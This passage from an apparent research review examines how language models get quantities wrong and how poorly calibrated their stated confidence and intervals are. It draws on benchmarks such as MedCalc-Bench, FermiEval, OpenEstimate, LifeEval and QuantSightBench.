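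The average error is 18.4%, although 90% of the answers are within 1% of the correct value. The eight worst answers account for 83% of that average. A model that overstated every dose by 18.4% would have the same average error, but none of its answers would be within 5% of the correct dose.

Accuracy also doesn't show how wrong the worst answers are. The model in the table scores 90% with a tolerance band of 5%, and it would score the same if its eight worst answers were off by only 6%. The share of answers that are wrong by more than a given factor is a more useful summary. In the table, 2% are off by more than a factor of two, and 0.8% by a factor of ten or more.

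Small tests can easily miss rare, large errors. If 0.8% of a model's answers are wrong by a factor of ten or more, a 100-question test has a 45% chance of revealing none of them.

### MedCalc-Bench

Some of the most detailed evidence on why models get quantities wrong comes from medicine. *MedCalc-Bench* (Khandekar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models can do the calculations that doctors use online calculators for. Each of the 1,047 questions comes with a patient note and asks for one value, such as a cholesterol level, a due date or a risk score. To answer, the model must recall the right formula or rule, find the right values in the note and do the arithmetic.

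The researchers chose 55 calculators that MDCalc, a website popular with clinicians, lists as its most used. Of these, 36 use an equation and 19 add up points according to rules. GPT-4 extracted the values each calculator needs from a collection of public patient notes, and medical professionals checked and corrected them. Only 34 calculators had suitable public notes. The researchers generated notes from templates for 10 of the others, and clinicians wrote notes for the remaining 11.

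For most equations, an answer is correct if it is within 5% of the true value. Scores and dates must match exactly. A percentage band would make little sense for a score, because a single point can move a patient into a different risk group. Only 40 questions concern doses, and they come from two calculators. If a model made tenfold or larger errors at the rate in the table above, there would be a 73% chance of seeing none in those 40 answers.

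GPT-4 had the best results at the time, answering 20.8% of the questions correctly when it had to give only the figure, 37.9% when it reasoned first, and 50.9% when the prompt also contained a worked example for the same calculator. These scores are now out of date. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (Krohn-Grimberghe, 2026) fixed more than 20 errors in the benchmark's calculators and used GPT-5.2-Thinking to put the highest attainable score at 95% to 97%.

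Khandekar and colleagues also had GPT-4 classify each wrong answer by its earliest mistake. When GPT-4 reasoned without an example, 35% of all its answers failed because of a wrong equation or rule, 19% because of a wrong value from the note and 8% because of the arithmetic. With a worked example, these shares were 20%, 13% and 16%. The arithmetic share probably rose because of how errors were classified, not because GPT-4 got worse at arithmetic. An answer that starts with the wrong formula never counts as an arithmetic error, so when the example supplies the formula, later arithmetic mistakes show up in the count.

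The paper reports accuracy and the causes of errors, but no distribution of error sizes. In one of its examples, GPT-4 calculated 215 − 10 − 385/5 as 142 instead of 128, an error of 11%. The published results don't show whether an error of this size is typical.

### Right answers from wrong steps

MedCalc-Bench gives credit for any figure inside the band, even if the model reached it by the wrong method. Wang and colleagues describe a question about a patient whose sodium reading needs correcting for high blood sugar. The right calculation is

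127 + 0.024 × (527 − 100) = 137.2,

but the model computed

127 + 0.016 × 527 = 135.4.

The model used the wrong coefficient and forgot to subtract 100. The second mistake partly cancelled the first, since the wrong coefficient alone would have given 133.8. MedCalc-Bench accepts anything between 130.4 and 144.1, so it marked the answer correct. The correction is only about 10 units, so a model could apply a third of it and still pass.

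To catch such cases, Wang and colleagues had another language model separately check the formula, the values taken from the note, the arithmetic and the final answer. They counted a response as correct only if it passed all four checks. They also removed 108 questions with faulty or outdated entries, which left 940. One group of the removed questions required answers in seconds, but the benchmark's answers were in milliseconds, a thousandfold mismatch.

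Under this scheme, GPT-4o's score fell from 62.7% to 43.6%. Wang and colleagues also replaced the 5% band with a much narrower one (±0.005 for an answer with two decimal places), so some answers may have failed only because they were less precise. The 19-point drop therefore doesn't measure how many answers had been right by luck.

The most detailed breakdown concerns Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model. A single response could contain several types of error.

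| Type of error | Count |
|---|---|
| Wrong or distorted formula | 757 |
| Arithmetic | 426 |
| Missing value | 308 |
| Misjudged clinical finding | 305 |
| Wrong value taken from the note | 301 |
| Unit conversion | 204 |
| Missing or wrong adjustment, such as for sex | 148 |
| Rounding | 11 |

Rounding errors were the rarest, though they are the most obvious reason to have a tolerance band. About one in twelve errors was a unit error. Wang and colleagues published only counts, so in a count of 204, an error by a factor of 2.2 is recorded the same way as an error by a factor of 88.

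In a test where the model had to supply formulas from memory, the formula was the first step to fail in 72% of wrong answers. The share for arithmetic is less certain because it depends on which model judges the answers. Without code to do the calculations, arithmetic was the first step to fail in 32% of wrong answers when DeepSeek-R1 was the judge, but in only 7% when GPT-4.1 was. On 46 questions that people also reviewed, the automatic judge was about as good as a second expert at deciding whether a formula was right, but it agreed with the experts on the type of error less often than non-experts did.

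### The same measurements in a different format

Nguyen, Shiri and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Large Language Models for Clinical Numeracy?*, tested whether the way a document presents its numbers affects the answers. They took the vital signs of 200 hospital patients, with between 1 and 50 sets of measurements each, and wrote questions of four kinds:

- Retrieval questions ask for a measurement at a given time.
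- Arithmetic questions ask for a calculated value, such as the average pressure in the arteries.
- Comparison questions ask when a measurement was highest or lowest, or when it first crossed a threshold.
- Aggregation questions ask how many times something happened, such as an abnormally fast heart rate.

The paper reports 1,624 questions, although its counts for the four tasks add up to 1,424. The researchers presented the same measurements as a list of fields and values, as sentences from a fixed template, and in wording taken from real patient notes. They tested 17 models and required answers to match exactly. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for GPT-5 and Gemma 3 4B, a small open model.

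| Task | GPT-5, structured list | GPT-5, note style | Gemma 3 4B, structured list | Gemma 3 4B, note style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 100 | 98.8 | 100 | 92.1 |
| Arithmetic | 97.3 | 93.5 | 79.2 | 73.0 |
| Comparison | 86.7 | 72.2 | 63.5 | 40.5 |
| Aggregation | 78.6 | 62.2 | 41.8 | 30.9 |

Putting the measurements into fixed sentences changed GPT-5's scores by less than two points. The wording of real notes lowered scores by far more, especially on tasks that require the model to look through many measurements.

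Nguyen and colleagues attribute much of this to abbreviations and missing units. On the aggregation task, abbreviating names (such as "HR" for "heart rate") and leaving out units lowered Gemma's score from 43.8% to 30.8%. This explanation works less well for stronger models. The same changes lowered GPT-4.1-mini's score only from 82.1% to 79.2%, while full note-style text lowered it to 71.6%. Length may explain some of the difference, because the note-style texts averaged 1,480 tokens and the fixed sentences 551. The researchers also checked 100 of the texts and found 96% correct, so a drop as small as GPT-5's on retrieval may come from errors in the texts.

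Models also made more errors when calculations had more steps. GPT-4.1-mini got 96.5% of one-step calculations right and 88.5% of three-step ones. Further training on medical text did not reliably help. MedGemma, a medical version of Gemma 3 4B, scored 1.6% on comparisons from the structured list, while Gemma scored 63.5%. Comparison answers are dates and times that must match exactly, so formatting may partly explain MedGemma's low score.

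The study published only accuracy, so the sizes of these errors are unknown.

### Round numbers, anchors and direction

A preference for certain numbers can distort an answer even when the model makes no identifiable mistake. In *CBEval* (2024), a study of cognitive biases in language models, a model graded 1,000 student essays from 1 to 100. The grades clustered on multiples of 5, and 65 was the most common. Such rounding has limited effects, since moving to the nearest multiple of 5 changes a grade by at most 2.5 points, and rounding a number to one significant figure changes it by at most a third.

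The preference for round numbers also depends on the task. Ansari found that instruction-tuned models avoid round numbers when they choose a number freely, while untuned models do not. Essay grades and freely chosen numbers have no true value, so these experiments cannot measure how much rounding distorts the facts models recall.

A number in the prompt can cause larger errors by pulling the answer towards itself, an effect known as anchoring. Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, first asked models whether a quantity, such as the number of fjords in Norway, was higher or lower than a given figure. They then asked for an estimate. They ran each question 100 times with a high anchor and 100 times with a low one, and calculated

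anchoring index = |median after high anchor − median after low anchor| / (high anchor − low anchor).

An anchoring index of 0 means the anchors had no effect, and 1 means the median answers were as far apart as the anchors. GPT-4o scored 0.34 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.28, while people typically score 0.4 to 0.6. With anchors of 1,000 and 3,000, an index of 0.34 would put GPT-4o's two median answers 680 apart.

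In another test, irrelevant numbers changed models' answers. One prompt mentioned that a slot machine had stopped on 114, then asked how much a pelican weighs. Across 40 such questions, GPT-4o's answers changed by an average of 11% and those of the tiny Llama-3.2-1B by 62%. Some of that change would have occurred without an anchor because sampled answers vary. However, Huang and colleagues discarded the highest and lowest 15% of answers and capped very large changes at 100%, which makes the averages more stable but removes the extreme errors that matter most for safety.

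Newer models can still be very susceptible to anchoring. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, used two anchors, the true value multiplied by 1.5 and the true value divided by 1.5. The prompt described both as the output of an unrelated random number generator. On a logarithmic version of the anchoring index, Qwen3-8B scored about 0.95 and gpt-oss-120b about 0.04. Because the high anchor was 2.25 times the low one, these scores imply that Qwen3-8B's answers were typically 2.2 times as large after the high anchor as after the low one, while gpt-oss-120b's were about 3% larger.

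GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 also showed little anchoring effect on average. However, Jhang's preliminary screening had indicated that GPT-6.1 Sol could already answer many of the questions correctly. A model that can recall the right figure doesn't need the anchor, so this result is weak evidence of how GPT-6.1 Sol would behave on quantities it hasn't learned.

Some causes produce errors in only one direction. Forgetting the Cockcroft–Gault factor for women makes the estimate too high, and reading pounds as kilograms makes a weight-based dose too large. Renda and colleagues found that models tended to overestimate in OpenEstimate, their benchmark of stated distributions. For medical calculations, the overall direction is unknown because Khandekar and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, and Nguyen and colleagues do not report how many wrong answers were too high or too low.

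## How often the true value falls inside a model's stated interval

When researchers test models on questions with known answers, the true value usually falls inside the stated interval far less often than the confidence level implies. With some models, this rate hardly changes whether the prompt asks for 60% or 95% intervals. The size of the shortfall depends heavily on the questions, and in a few cases researchers found intervals that were too wide.

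### IntervalQA

IntervalQA, an early set of questions for such tests, came out of research on forecasting. In *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks*, Zou, Xiao and colleagues (2022) wanted models to predict quantities that range over many orders of magnitude, but had fewer than 1,000 numeric questions to train them on. So they gathered about 30,000 questions with numeric answers from existing sets of trivia, arithmetic, competition maths and exam questions.

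Researchers trained versions of DeBERTa-v3, a small language model that reads text but doesn't write it, to produce a best estimate and ten intervals per question, with nominal levels from 50% to 95%. If too few true values fell inside the intervals at some level, the training penalized lower ends that were above the true value and upper ends that were below it. Otherwise it penalized the width of the intervals.

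Zou and colleagues scored the intervals with a root-mean-square calibration error, which combines the gaps between nominal level and coverage at all ten levels. They designed it to check calibration for answers of every size, because a model's 80% intervals might look perfect on average even if they covered all the small quantities and only 60% of the large ones.

The largest model (304 million parameters) gave narrower and better calibrated intervals than the smallest (22 million). The error fell from 19.1% to 13.5%, and the median width fell from 2,072 to 305. But these models had special training and a separate output for each interval. A chatbot writes the two ends of an interval as ordinary text, so later researchers tested coverage by prompting.

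### FermiEval

Epstein and colleagues built FermiEval from Science Olympiad questions, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania (about 10¹³) or how many pounds of ants live on Earth (about 10¹¹). They used 500 questions to tune correction methods and another 500 for testing. They asked models for two whole numbers, L and U, such that the range from 10ᴸ to 10ᵁ would contain the answer with a probability of 90%, 95%, 99% or 99.8%. The two numbers could be equal if the model was that confident in a single power of ten.

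The main models were GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small Grok model (called Grok-3-mini in the paper's text and Grok 4 Fast in its results). On average, their 99% intervals contained the true answer only 65% of the time. Asking for a higher confidence level made almost no difference. GPT-4o-mini's intervals contained the true answer 63% of the time at the 90% level, 59% at 95% and 64% at 99%. With 500 questions, each figure has a margin of error of about four points, so the differences may be due to chance. Three open models were also overconfident.

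The whole-number format doesn't explain the shortfall, because rounding to whole powers of ten should push coverage above the requested level. For example, if 10⁵ has a probability of 70% and 10⁶ has 25%, the smallest interval with at least a 90% chance of containing the true value includes both and covers 95%.

The interval scores also suggest that GPT-4o-mini gave almost the same narrow intervals at the 90% and 95% levels. The penalty factor for a miss doubles from 20 to 40 between these levels, so keeping the same narrow intervals would roughly double the score. The model's score rose from 27.9 to 55.6.

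The misses must have been large on average. The score of 27.9 is the average width plus 20 times the average distance by which the true value fell outside the interval. If the score is in powers of ten, like the answers, and the intervals were two powers of ten wide on average, the 37% of intervals that missed would have missed by an average of 3.5 powers of ten. A few extreme misses may account for much of this, since the true answers range from 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to 10¹⁰⁰.

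### Intervals that ignore the requested level

Psychologists call excessive certainty that one's answers are accurate overprecision, and often test people for it by asking for intervals. In *Gauging Overprecision in LLMs*, Bahaj, Rahimi and colleagues (2025) applied this test to GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini. They asked for intervals at five confidence levels on nearly 7,000 numeric questions about finance, medicine and general knowledge (from MMLU). The table shows GPT-4o-mini's coverage when the prompt did not ask for step-by-step reasoning.

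| Requested level | Finance | Medicine | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 17.0% | 60.4% | 68.9% |
| 70% | 16.1% | 59.8% | 68.0% |
| 80% | 18.3% | 60.6% | 68.1% |
| 90% | 19.0% | 60.4% | 68.2% |
| 95% | 21.1% | 60.3% | 67.1% |

The model's coverage was about the same at every requested level, except in finance, where it rose with the level by about four points. It is therefore a coincidence that the 60% intervals look almost perfectly calibrated in medicine and slightly too wide on MMLU.

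Bahaj and colleagues also report almost no correlation between the requested level and the width of the interval. This is weaker evidence than the flat coverage because the answers in the three sets range from small numbers to trillions, so a few enormous intervals could hide a consistent change in all the others.

Relative to the size of the numbers, intervals were widest in finance, where coverage was lowest, and narrowest on MMLU, where coverage was highest. So the models widened their intervals on harder questions, though not enough, and they didn't adjust the width to the request.

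Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4o-mini's average coverage from 60% to 67% in medicine and from 68% to 80% on MMLU. It made little difference to GPT-3.5-turbo, and coverage still didn't follow the requested level. With reasoning, GPT-4o-mini's 60% intervals on MMLU contained the true value 81% of the time, so they were far too wide, while its 95% intervals contained it 80% of the time, so they were too narrow.

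In another experiment, Bahaj and colleagues showed GPT-4o-mini three of its own earlier intervals, described as answers from a group of people, and asked it to propose a better one. Coverage in medicine fell to 51%. Psychological studies cited in the paper found that people's intervals tend to improve when they see other participants' answers. The difference may arise because other people bring new information, while three answers from the same model may repeat the same mistake.

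### The perception-tunnel hypothesis

Epstein and colleagues propose that a "perception tunnel" explains the plateau in FermiEval. Under this hypothesis, a model can infer a full probability distribution F for an answer, but in each response it uses only one continuous slice of F and treats that slice as the whole distribution. The slice contains a fixed share β of the total probability, and its position varies at random between responses. The model then correctly calculates the ends of the requested interval for the slice instead of for F.

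An interval with nominal level 1 − α contains that share of the slice. If F itself is well calibrated, this gives

coverage = β × (1 − α).

If β is 0.65, then 90% intervals cover 58.5% of true values, 95% intervals cover 61.8% and 99% intervals cover 64.4%. Coverage can't exceed 65% at any requested level. This fits the FermiEval results, and Epstein and colleagues suggest using the plateau to estimate β. Intervals built from GPT-4o-mini's token probabilities covered 85% to 90% of the same answers, which also supports this explanation. The model's probabilities were evidently more spread out than the intervals it wrote.

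However, levels of 90% and above are a weak test, because a model whose intervals did not depend on the requested level would also produce a plateau. Lower levels would distinguish the two explanations. With β at 0.65, a 50% interval should cover about 33% of true values, but it would still cover about 65% if the requested level had no effect.

FermiEval did not test levels below 90%, but Bahaj and colleagues did, with the same model, GPT-4o-mini. On medical questions, the model's 60.3% coverage at the 95% level implies a β of about 0.63, which predicts 38% coverage at the 60% level. The measured coverage was 60.4%. This counts against the hypothesis, but not decisively, because the formula assumes a smooth distribution and many exam questions have one exact answer that the model either recalls or doesn't. If it recalls the answer, even a very narrow interval will contain it.

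If the hypothesis is right, a model's intervals should also move when it answers the same question repeatedly. With β at 0.65, the lower end of a 90% interval should fall anywhere from the 3rd to the 38th percentile of F, and the upper end should move with it. If the intervals hardly moved but still missed the true value a third of the time, randomly placed slices could not explain the misses.

Bahaj and colleagues' data allow a rough check. They merged three intervals for each question by taking the lowest lower end and the highest upper end. If three slices fall at random, the merged interval should on average cover

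β × (1 − α) + (1 − β)/2.

The hypothesis predicts that GPT-4o-mini's 95% intervals would contain the true value 79% of the time in medicine and 60% in finance. The actual figures were 71% and 36%. Either the model's answers varied less than the hypothesis requires, or the distribution F was wrong. The second is plausible in finance, where the correct answers depend on details in particular companies' reports.

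Epstein and colleagues also suggest that written reasoning contributes to overconfidence, because an answer looks more certain once the model has committed to one line of reasoning. If this were the main cause of overconfident intervals, asking for reasoning should lower coverage. But in Bahaj and colleagues' test, asking for reasoning raised GPT-4o-mini's coverage, perhaps because it also improved the estimates.

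### When the question fixes the width

A researcher can also fix the width of an interval and ask the model for the probability that the true value falls inside it. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) does this with LifeEval, a set of 808 questions about how long a person will live. The prompt gives the person's sex and minimum age. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth.

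US life tables give the true probability for any guess. For a guess of k years and a radius of r years, it is

P(within r) = Σᵢ Sᵢ × qᵢ, for i from k − r to k + r,

where Sᵢ is the probability of surviving from the minimum age to age i, and qᵢ is the probability that someone who reaches age i dies at that age. LifeEval can therefore compare each stated probability with a true one, without waiting to count hits and misses.

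The 11 models were more overconfident at smaller radii. For a radius of one year, they stated an average confidence of 34.2%, but the true probability was 9.6%. For 20 years, they were underconfident, stating 80.5% when the true probability was 92.0%. Averaging over all four radii would hide errors in both directions.

The guesses were good. The best possible guesses would have an average probability of success of 56.8%, and all but one model reached 53% or more. But the models' confidence didn't change enough with the radius. Michael and colleagues measured this as the slope of overconfidence against difficulty. A slope of 1 means that confidence stays the same as the questions get harder, and a slope of 0 means that it falls as much as it should. The slope was 0.996 for Claude Haiku 3 and 0.053 for DeepSeek-R1.

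The five reasoning models did much better than the six chat models. The reasoning models' average confidence was 53.5%, and their average true probability was 54.2%. The correlation between confidence and true probability was 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the chat models.

People are also overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, which psychologists call the hard–easy effect. Michael and colleagues think it arises because confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy and changes less with difficulty than accuracy does. This would produce the effect even without a motive such as wanting to look competent.

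Like people, the models preferred round numbers. Chat models stated a multiple of 5% in 91% of their answers, and reasoning models did so in 61%. But finer-grained confidence isn't necessarily better. *A Calibration Benchmark for LLM Beliefs Across a Taxonomic Hierarchy*, a small informal test, found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 used more distinct confidence values than Claude Sonnet 5 but was worse calibrated.

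LifeEval, like the marble prompts of Lovering and colleagues, tests uncertainty about chance events, so a model could do well on it and still be overconfident about a fact such as a city's population. Michael and colleagues also acknowledge that the life tables may have been in the training data.

### OpenEstimate

Renda and colleagues wanted questions that a model could reason about but probably couldn't answer from memory. For OpenEstimate, they calculated 178 averages and proportions, 74 from the US health survey NHANES, 61 from the investment database PitchBook, and 43 from Glassdoor job listings. Most describe a randomly chosen subgroup. For example, one is the average weight of US adults with diabetes whose blood mercury falls within a certain range. They kept a subgroup only if its average differed enough from the overall average.

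The model had to choose a normal, lognormal or beta distribution and state its parameters. The normal distribution is the bell curve, the lognormal suits positive quantities with a long upper tail, and the beta suits proportions. This format makes new errors possible. A lognormal distribution takes the logarithm of the median as a parameter, so the prompt included a warning that entering 30 for a median of $30 would set the median to about $10 trillion.

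Renda and colleagues compared the model's answers with estimates from five randomly chosen data points, such as five patients or five job listings. The CRPS ratio is the model's error divided by the error of this baseline, so a value above 1 means the baseline was more accurate.

| Model | Company funding (PitchBook) | Health (NHANES) | Salaries (Glassdoor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 1.01 | 1.17 | 2.42 |
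| o3-mini | 0.99 | 1.35 | 3.17 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.04 | 1.65 | 2.50 |
| GPT-4o | 1.10 | 1.86 | 3.31 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.13 | 2.76 | 4.56 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.74 | 19.17 | 10.56 |

Only o3-mini beat the five data points, narrowly and only on company funding. The models' low ratios on funding don't necessarily reflect better knowledge, because funding varies so much between companies that five of them probably give a poor estimate of the average. Salaries vary less, so five job listings are harder to beat. Llama 3 8B's ratio of 19 on health comes largely from misread units, so the researchers left it out of much of their analysis.

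o4-mini's best estimate, the mean of its distribution, was closer to the truth than an estimate from five real data points for 74% of the health statistics, 51% of the funding statistics and 37% of the salary statistics. It was closer than an estimate from 30 data points for 38%, 51% and 9%, respectively. Renda and colleagues summarize the models' knowledge as worth about five data points. Combining o4-mini's distribution with five data points gave a better estimate than the data alone about 70% of the time in all three domains.

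The models systematically overestimated. If their distributions were calibrated, the true value would fall in the lowest quarter 25% of the time, but it fell there more often with every model family. For company funding, too many true values also fell in the highest quarter, so those distributions were too narrow as well as too high.

Renda and colleagues, however, found that the models were underconfident about salaries. More true values lay close to the centre than the stated distributions implied, so the models could have given narrower ones. This doesn't mean that the salary estimates were accurate, and they were also the worst compared with five data points.

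Within each domain, the researchers also checked whether a model's estimates were more accurate when the stated uncertainty was lower. This was true for health, but not reliably for salaries or company funding, and the strength of the link depended more on the domain than on the model. Someone using these models for health statistics could reasonably check the estimates with the widest distributions first, but this might not work for company funding.

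In tests of o4-mini and GPT-4o, changing the temperature, the amount of reasoning, the system prompt or the way of asking for the distribution made no important difference.

### Newer models

Most of the models in these tests are small or dated. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested 11 newer models on 1,000 questions about events between September 2025 and January 2026, such as how large the silver shortage would be. All the models' training data ended before September 2025. In the main test, the models could search a fixed collection of earlier news articles, but every model's 90% intervals contained the true value less than 90% of the time.

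| Model | Coverage of 90% intervals |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.1% |
| Grok 4 | 76.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 74.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 62.7% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 61.5% |

Qin and Andriushchenko tested three of the newer models at confidence levels of 80%, 90% and 95%. All three widened their intervals as the level rose, but not by enough, so the gap between the requested level and actual coverage grew. All 11 models also tended to give wider intervals when their estimates were less accurate. GPT-4o-mini's coverage, by contrast, stayed flat as the requested level rose, though it was tested on different questions.

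The models' intervals missed the true value most often when it was large. For true values between 1 and 10, most models gave intervals that contained the true value more than 80% of the time. For values above 100,000, most models' intervals contained it less than 65% of the time, and several models' intervals did so less than half the time.

The intervals were worse when the prompt didn't specify a confidence level. Coverage fell from 75% to 68% for GPT-5.4 and from 74% to 67% for Claude Opus 4.6. This matters in ordinary use because people rarely specify a level. When asked for Montreal's population in 2027, GPT-5.1 gave a "plausible range" of 4.52 to 4.96 million for the metropolitan area without a probability.

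Coverage generally improved with each generation of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models, so later models may come closer to 90%. But higher coverage didn't always mean better intervals, since GPT-5.1 had a better interval score than GPT-5.4 despite slightly lower coverage.

In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) found far lower coverage with models of similar age. They asked 11 models for 400 statistics about personality, health and jobs, such as the percentage of Germans who are extremely conscientious. The models' 95% intervals contained the true value 9% to 44% of the time. The rate was 43% for Claude Opus 4.5, 20% for GPT-5.2 and under 10% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

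Both studies tested Claude Opus 4.5. In one of Qin and Andriushchenko's tests, which supplied background information with each question, the model's 90% intervals contained the true value 65% to 73% of the time. Users therefore can't assume that a coverage figure measured on one set of questions applies to another.

The wording may have contributed to the low coverage. One sample question asks for the percentage "and a 95% confidence interval". A model could take this to mean the sampling error of a large survey, which may be only a point or two, rather than its own uncertainty about the figure. OpenEstimate's prompt was more explicit in asking for uncertainty about the population figure.

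The direction of error also differed between studies, so neither underestimation nor overestimation can be taken as a general rule for health figures. In Hobor and colleagues' test on health percentages, the median answer was 18%, below the true median of 40%. Renda and colleagues used the same health survey but tested other models on a different mix of statistics, and found overestimation.

More reasoning did not consistently improve coverage. In Qin and Andriushchenko's test, raising the reasoning effort from low to high increased Claude Opus 4.5's coverage from 65% to 73%, but GPT-5.1's coverage peaked at medium effort. Hobor and colleagues found that higher effort widened the intervals without significantly improving coverage. The two models without extended reasoning were about as overconfident as the rest.

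Even wide intervals can miss the true value if they are in the wrong place. This was the main problem in *Algorithmic Blindness in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how well models predict the performance of algorithms. The stated ranges were 8 to 27 times as wide as the algorithms' true confidence intervals, yet GPT-5's covered only 15% of the true values and Gemini 3's only 13%. Ranges chosen at random covered 36.5%. Of the eight models, only Claude did better than that, at 39.4%, and the difference could be due to chance.

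Models' intervals can miss the true value too often even when the models have data to analyse. *CausalDS* (2026) tested 12 models as data-science agents that had to estimate the average effect of an intervention and give a 95% interval. Coverage was below 95% for every model on both exams, and well below for most. Some intervals were centred near the true value but were too narrow, while others were centred on the wrong value. The model with the best coverage on the more realistic exam did not have the highest overall score, although that exam had only seven such interval questions per run.

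## Whether models signal uncertainty about numbers as well as about other facts

Models are often too sure of the quantities they state, but interval tests can't show whether this is because the answers are numbers. FermiEval and OpenEstimate, for example, have no questions with names or places as answers for comparison. A researcher would need to use questions of equal difficulty and check whether confidence follows correctness less closely when the answer is a quantity than when it is a name, a place, or a yes or no. No published study appears to have done this. The nearest evidence suggests that models get numbers wrong somewhat more often than other facts, but that doesn't by itself make their confidence in numbers less informative.

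### How the answer format distorts the comparison

Numbers are harder to guess correctly than most other answers. Suppose a model knows 60 of 100 facts and guesses the other 40. It states 95% confidence when it knows and 75% when it guesses, so its average confidence is 87%. About half of its guesses will be right on yes-or-no questions, a quarter on questions with four options, and almost none when it must produce a figure, so its overall accuracy will be about 80%, 70% and 60% respectively.

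| Format | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 80% | 7 points | 0.88 |
| Four options | 70% | 17 points | 0.93 |
| Open-ended number | 60% | 27 points | 1.00 |

A model with the same knowledge and the same stated confidence on both looks almost four times as overconfident on open-ended numbers as on yes-or-no questions. Measured by AUROC, however, its confidence looks more informative on numbers. Lucky guesses lower AUROC because they are right answers given with low confidence, and they are rare when the answer is an open-ended number. Researchers could therefore conclude that models signal uncertainty about numbers worse or better than about other facts, depending on the measure they use.

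A name is usually either right or wrong, but whether a number close to the true value counts as an error depends on how much tolerance the researcher allows. Changing that tolerance can therefore make numbers look better or worse calibrated than names.

Models may also know fewer numbers than names, and this alone could make them more overconfident about numbers. In LifeEval, the test on life expectancy, confidence fell too little as questions got harder. When that happens, models will be more overconfident in any harder category.

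### Confidence in short factual answers

The best-known calibration tests on general facts come from OpenAI's SimpleQA, which Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. It has 4,326 short, single-answer questions, such as who received a certain award in 2010.

In one test, models gave their best guess and a percentage for how confident they were. They were more accurate when they stated higher confidence, but their stated confidence was consistently too high. In the other test, the researchers asked each question 100 times at a temperature of 1 and compared the frequency of the most common answer with how often that answer was right. For o1-preview, an early reasoning model, the two rates were roughly equal. GPT-4o and o1-preview were better calibrated than their smaller "mini" versions on both tests.

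SimpleQA probably exaggerates how overconfident models are. Its question writers kept a question only if at least one of four responses from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, was wrong. This removed many easy questions on which high confidence would have been justified.

The frequency test also puts numbers at a disadvantage compared with names, because it grouped answers by matching their text and so ignored how close the figures were to each other.

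By the researchers' count, 32.8% of SimpleQA's answers are dates, 24.1% are people, 15.3% are numbers and 9.9% are places. Their calibration results combine all of these answer types.

Newer models can still be badly overconfident on some tasks. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) asked models from six labs, including Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. The models routinely stated 90 to 100 but were right far less often, and none declined to answer. Under a provisional regrading that counted fewer answers as wrong, about half of the wrong answers still had a stated confidence above 80.

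GPT-5.6 Sol was much better calibrated on a yes-or-no task. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), the model's average confidence was only 0.1 points above its accuracy, while models tested a month earlier were overconfident by up to 29 points. But even the newer models' confidence was at most 12.4 points higher on right answers than on wrong ones. Since one model can be well calibrated on average in one test and overconfident in another, comparing a study of numbers with a separate study of names provides only weak evidence about how answer type affects calibration.

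### Medical multiple-choice questions

Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions*, tested 12 models on 655 questions from medical licensing exams and two rewordings of each, for a total of 1,965. The models had to divide 100% among the four options. Their confidence averaged 76.1% when they were right and 74.4% when they were wrong. The table shows five of the models.

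| Model | Accuracy | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.0% | 70.5% | 67.4% |
| GPT-4o | 73.8% | 64.4% | 59.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 63.4% | 59.5% | 53.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 49.0% | 81.6% | 82.9% |
| Qwen2 7B | 46.0% | 74.4% | 76.4% |

Llama 3 70B had the largest difference, at 5.9 points. Weaker models tended to be more confident. GPT-3.5's average confidence was 33 points above its accuracy, while GPT-4o's was 11 points below its own.

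*Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 2,522 US exam questions. Each model gave the letter of its answer and a confidence from 0 to 100, without reasoning first. The letter's token probability separated right answers from wrong ones much better than stated confidence did, with AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.87 compared with 0.51 to 0.70. For GPT-4o, 98% of answers above the best probability threshold were right, compared with 66% of those below it. That threshold rounds to 100%, so a user would have to look at small fractions of a percent to tell a reliable answer from a doubtful one.

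How a model is asked for its confidence seems to matter a great deal. GPT-4o's confidence averaged 63% when it had to divide 100% among the options, but was typically above 80 when it gave a single rating. These results come from two studies that used different exams, which may explain some of the difference.

Token probabilities may not have the same advantage for doses or other open-ended figures. The models in this study answered with a single letter and without reasoning first, which avoided the problems that multi-token figures and written reasoning cause. Token probability can be a weak signal even for single letters. On exam questions from mainland China, its AUROC fell to 0.56 for Phi-3-Mini and 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B.

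### Errors and confidence by type of answer

*Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) examined 400 real dialogues between users and 25 models. The error rate was 60% for mathematical and number problems and also 60% for questions about dates and times, compared with 42% for the next-highest topic, AI models and machine learning. Each rate must rest on a small sample, since the 400 dialogues were spread over many topics.

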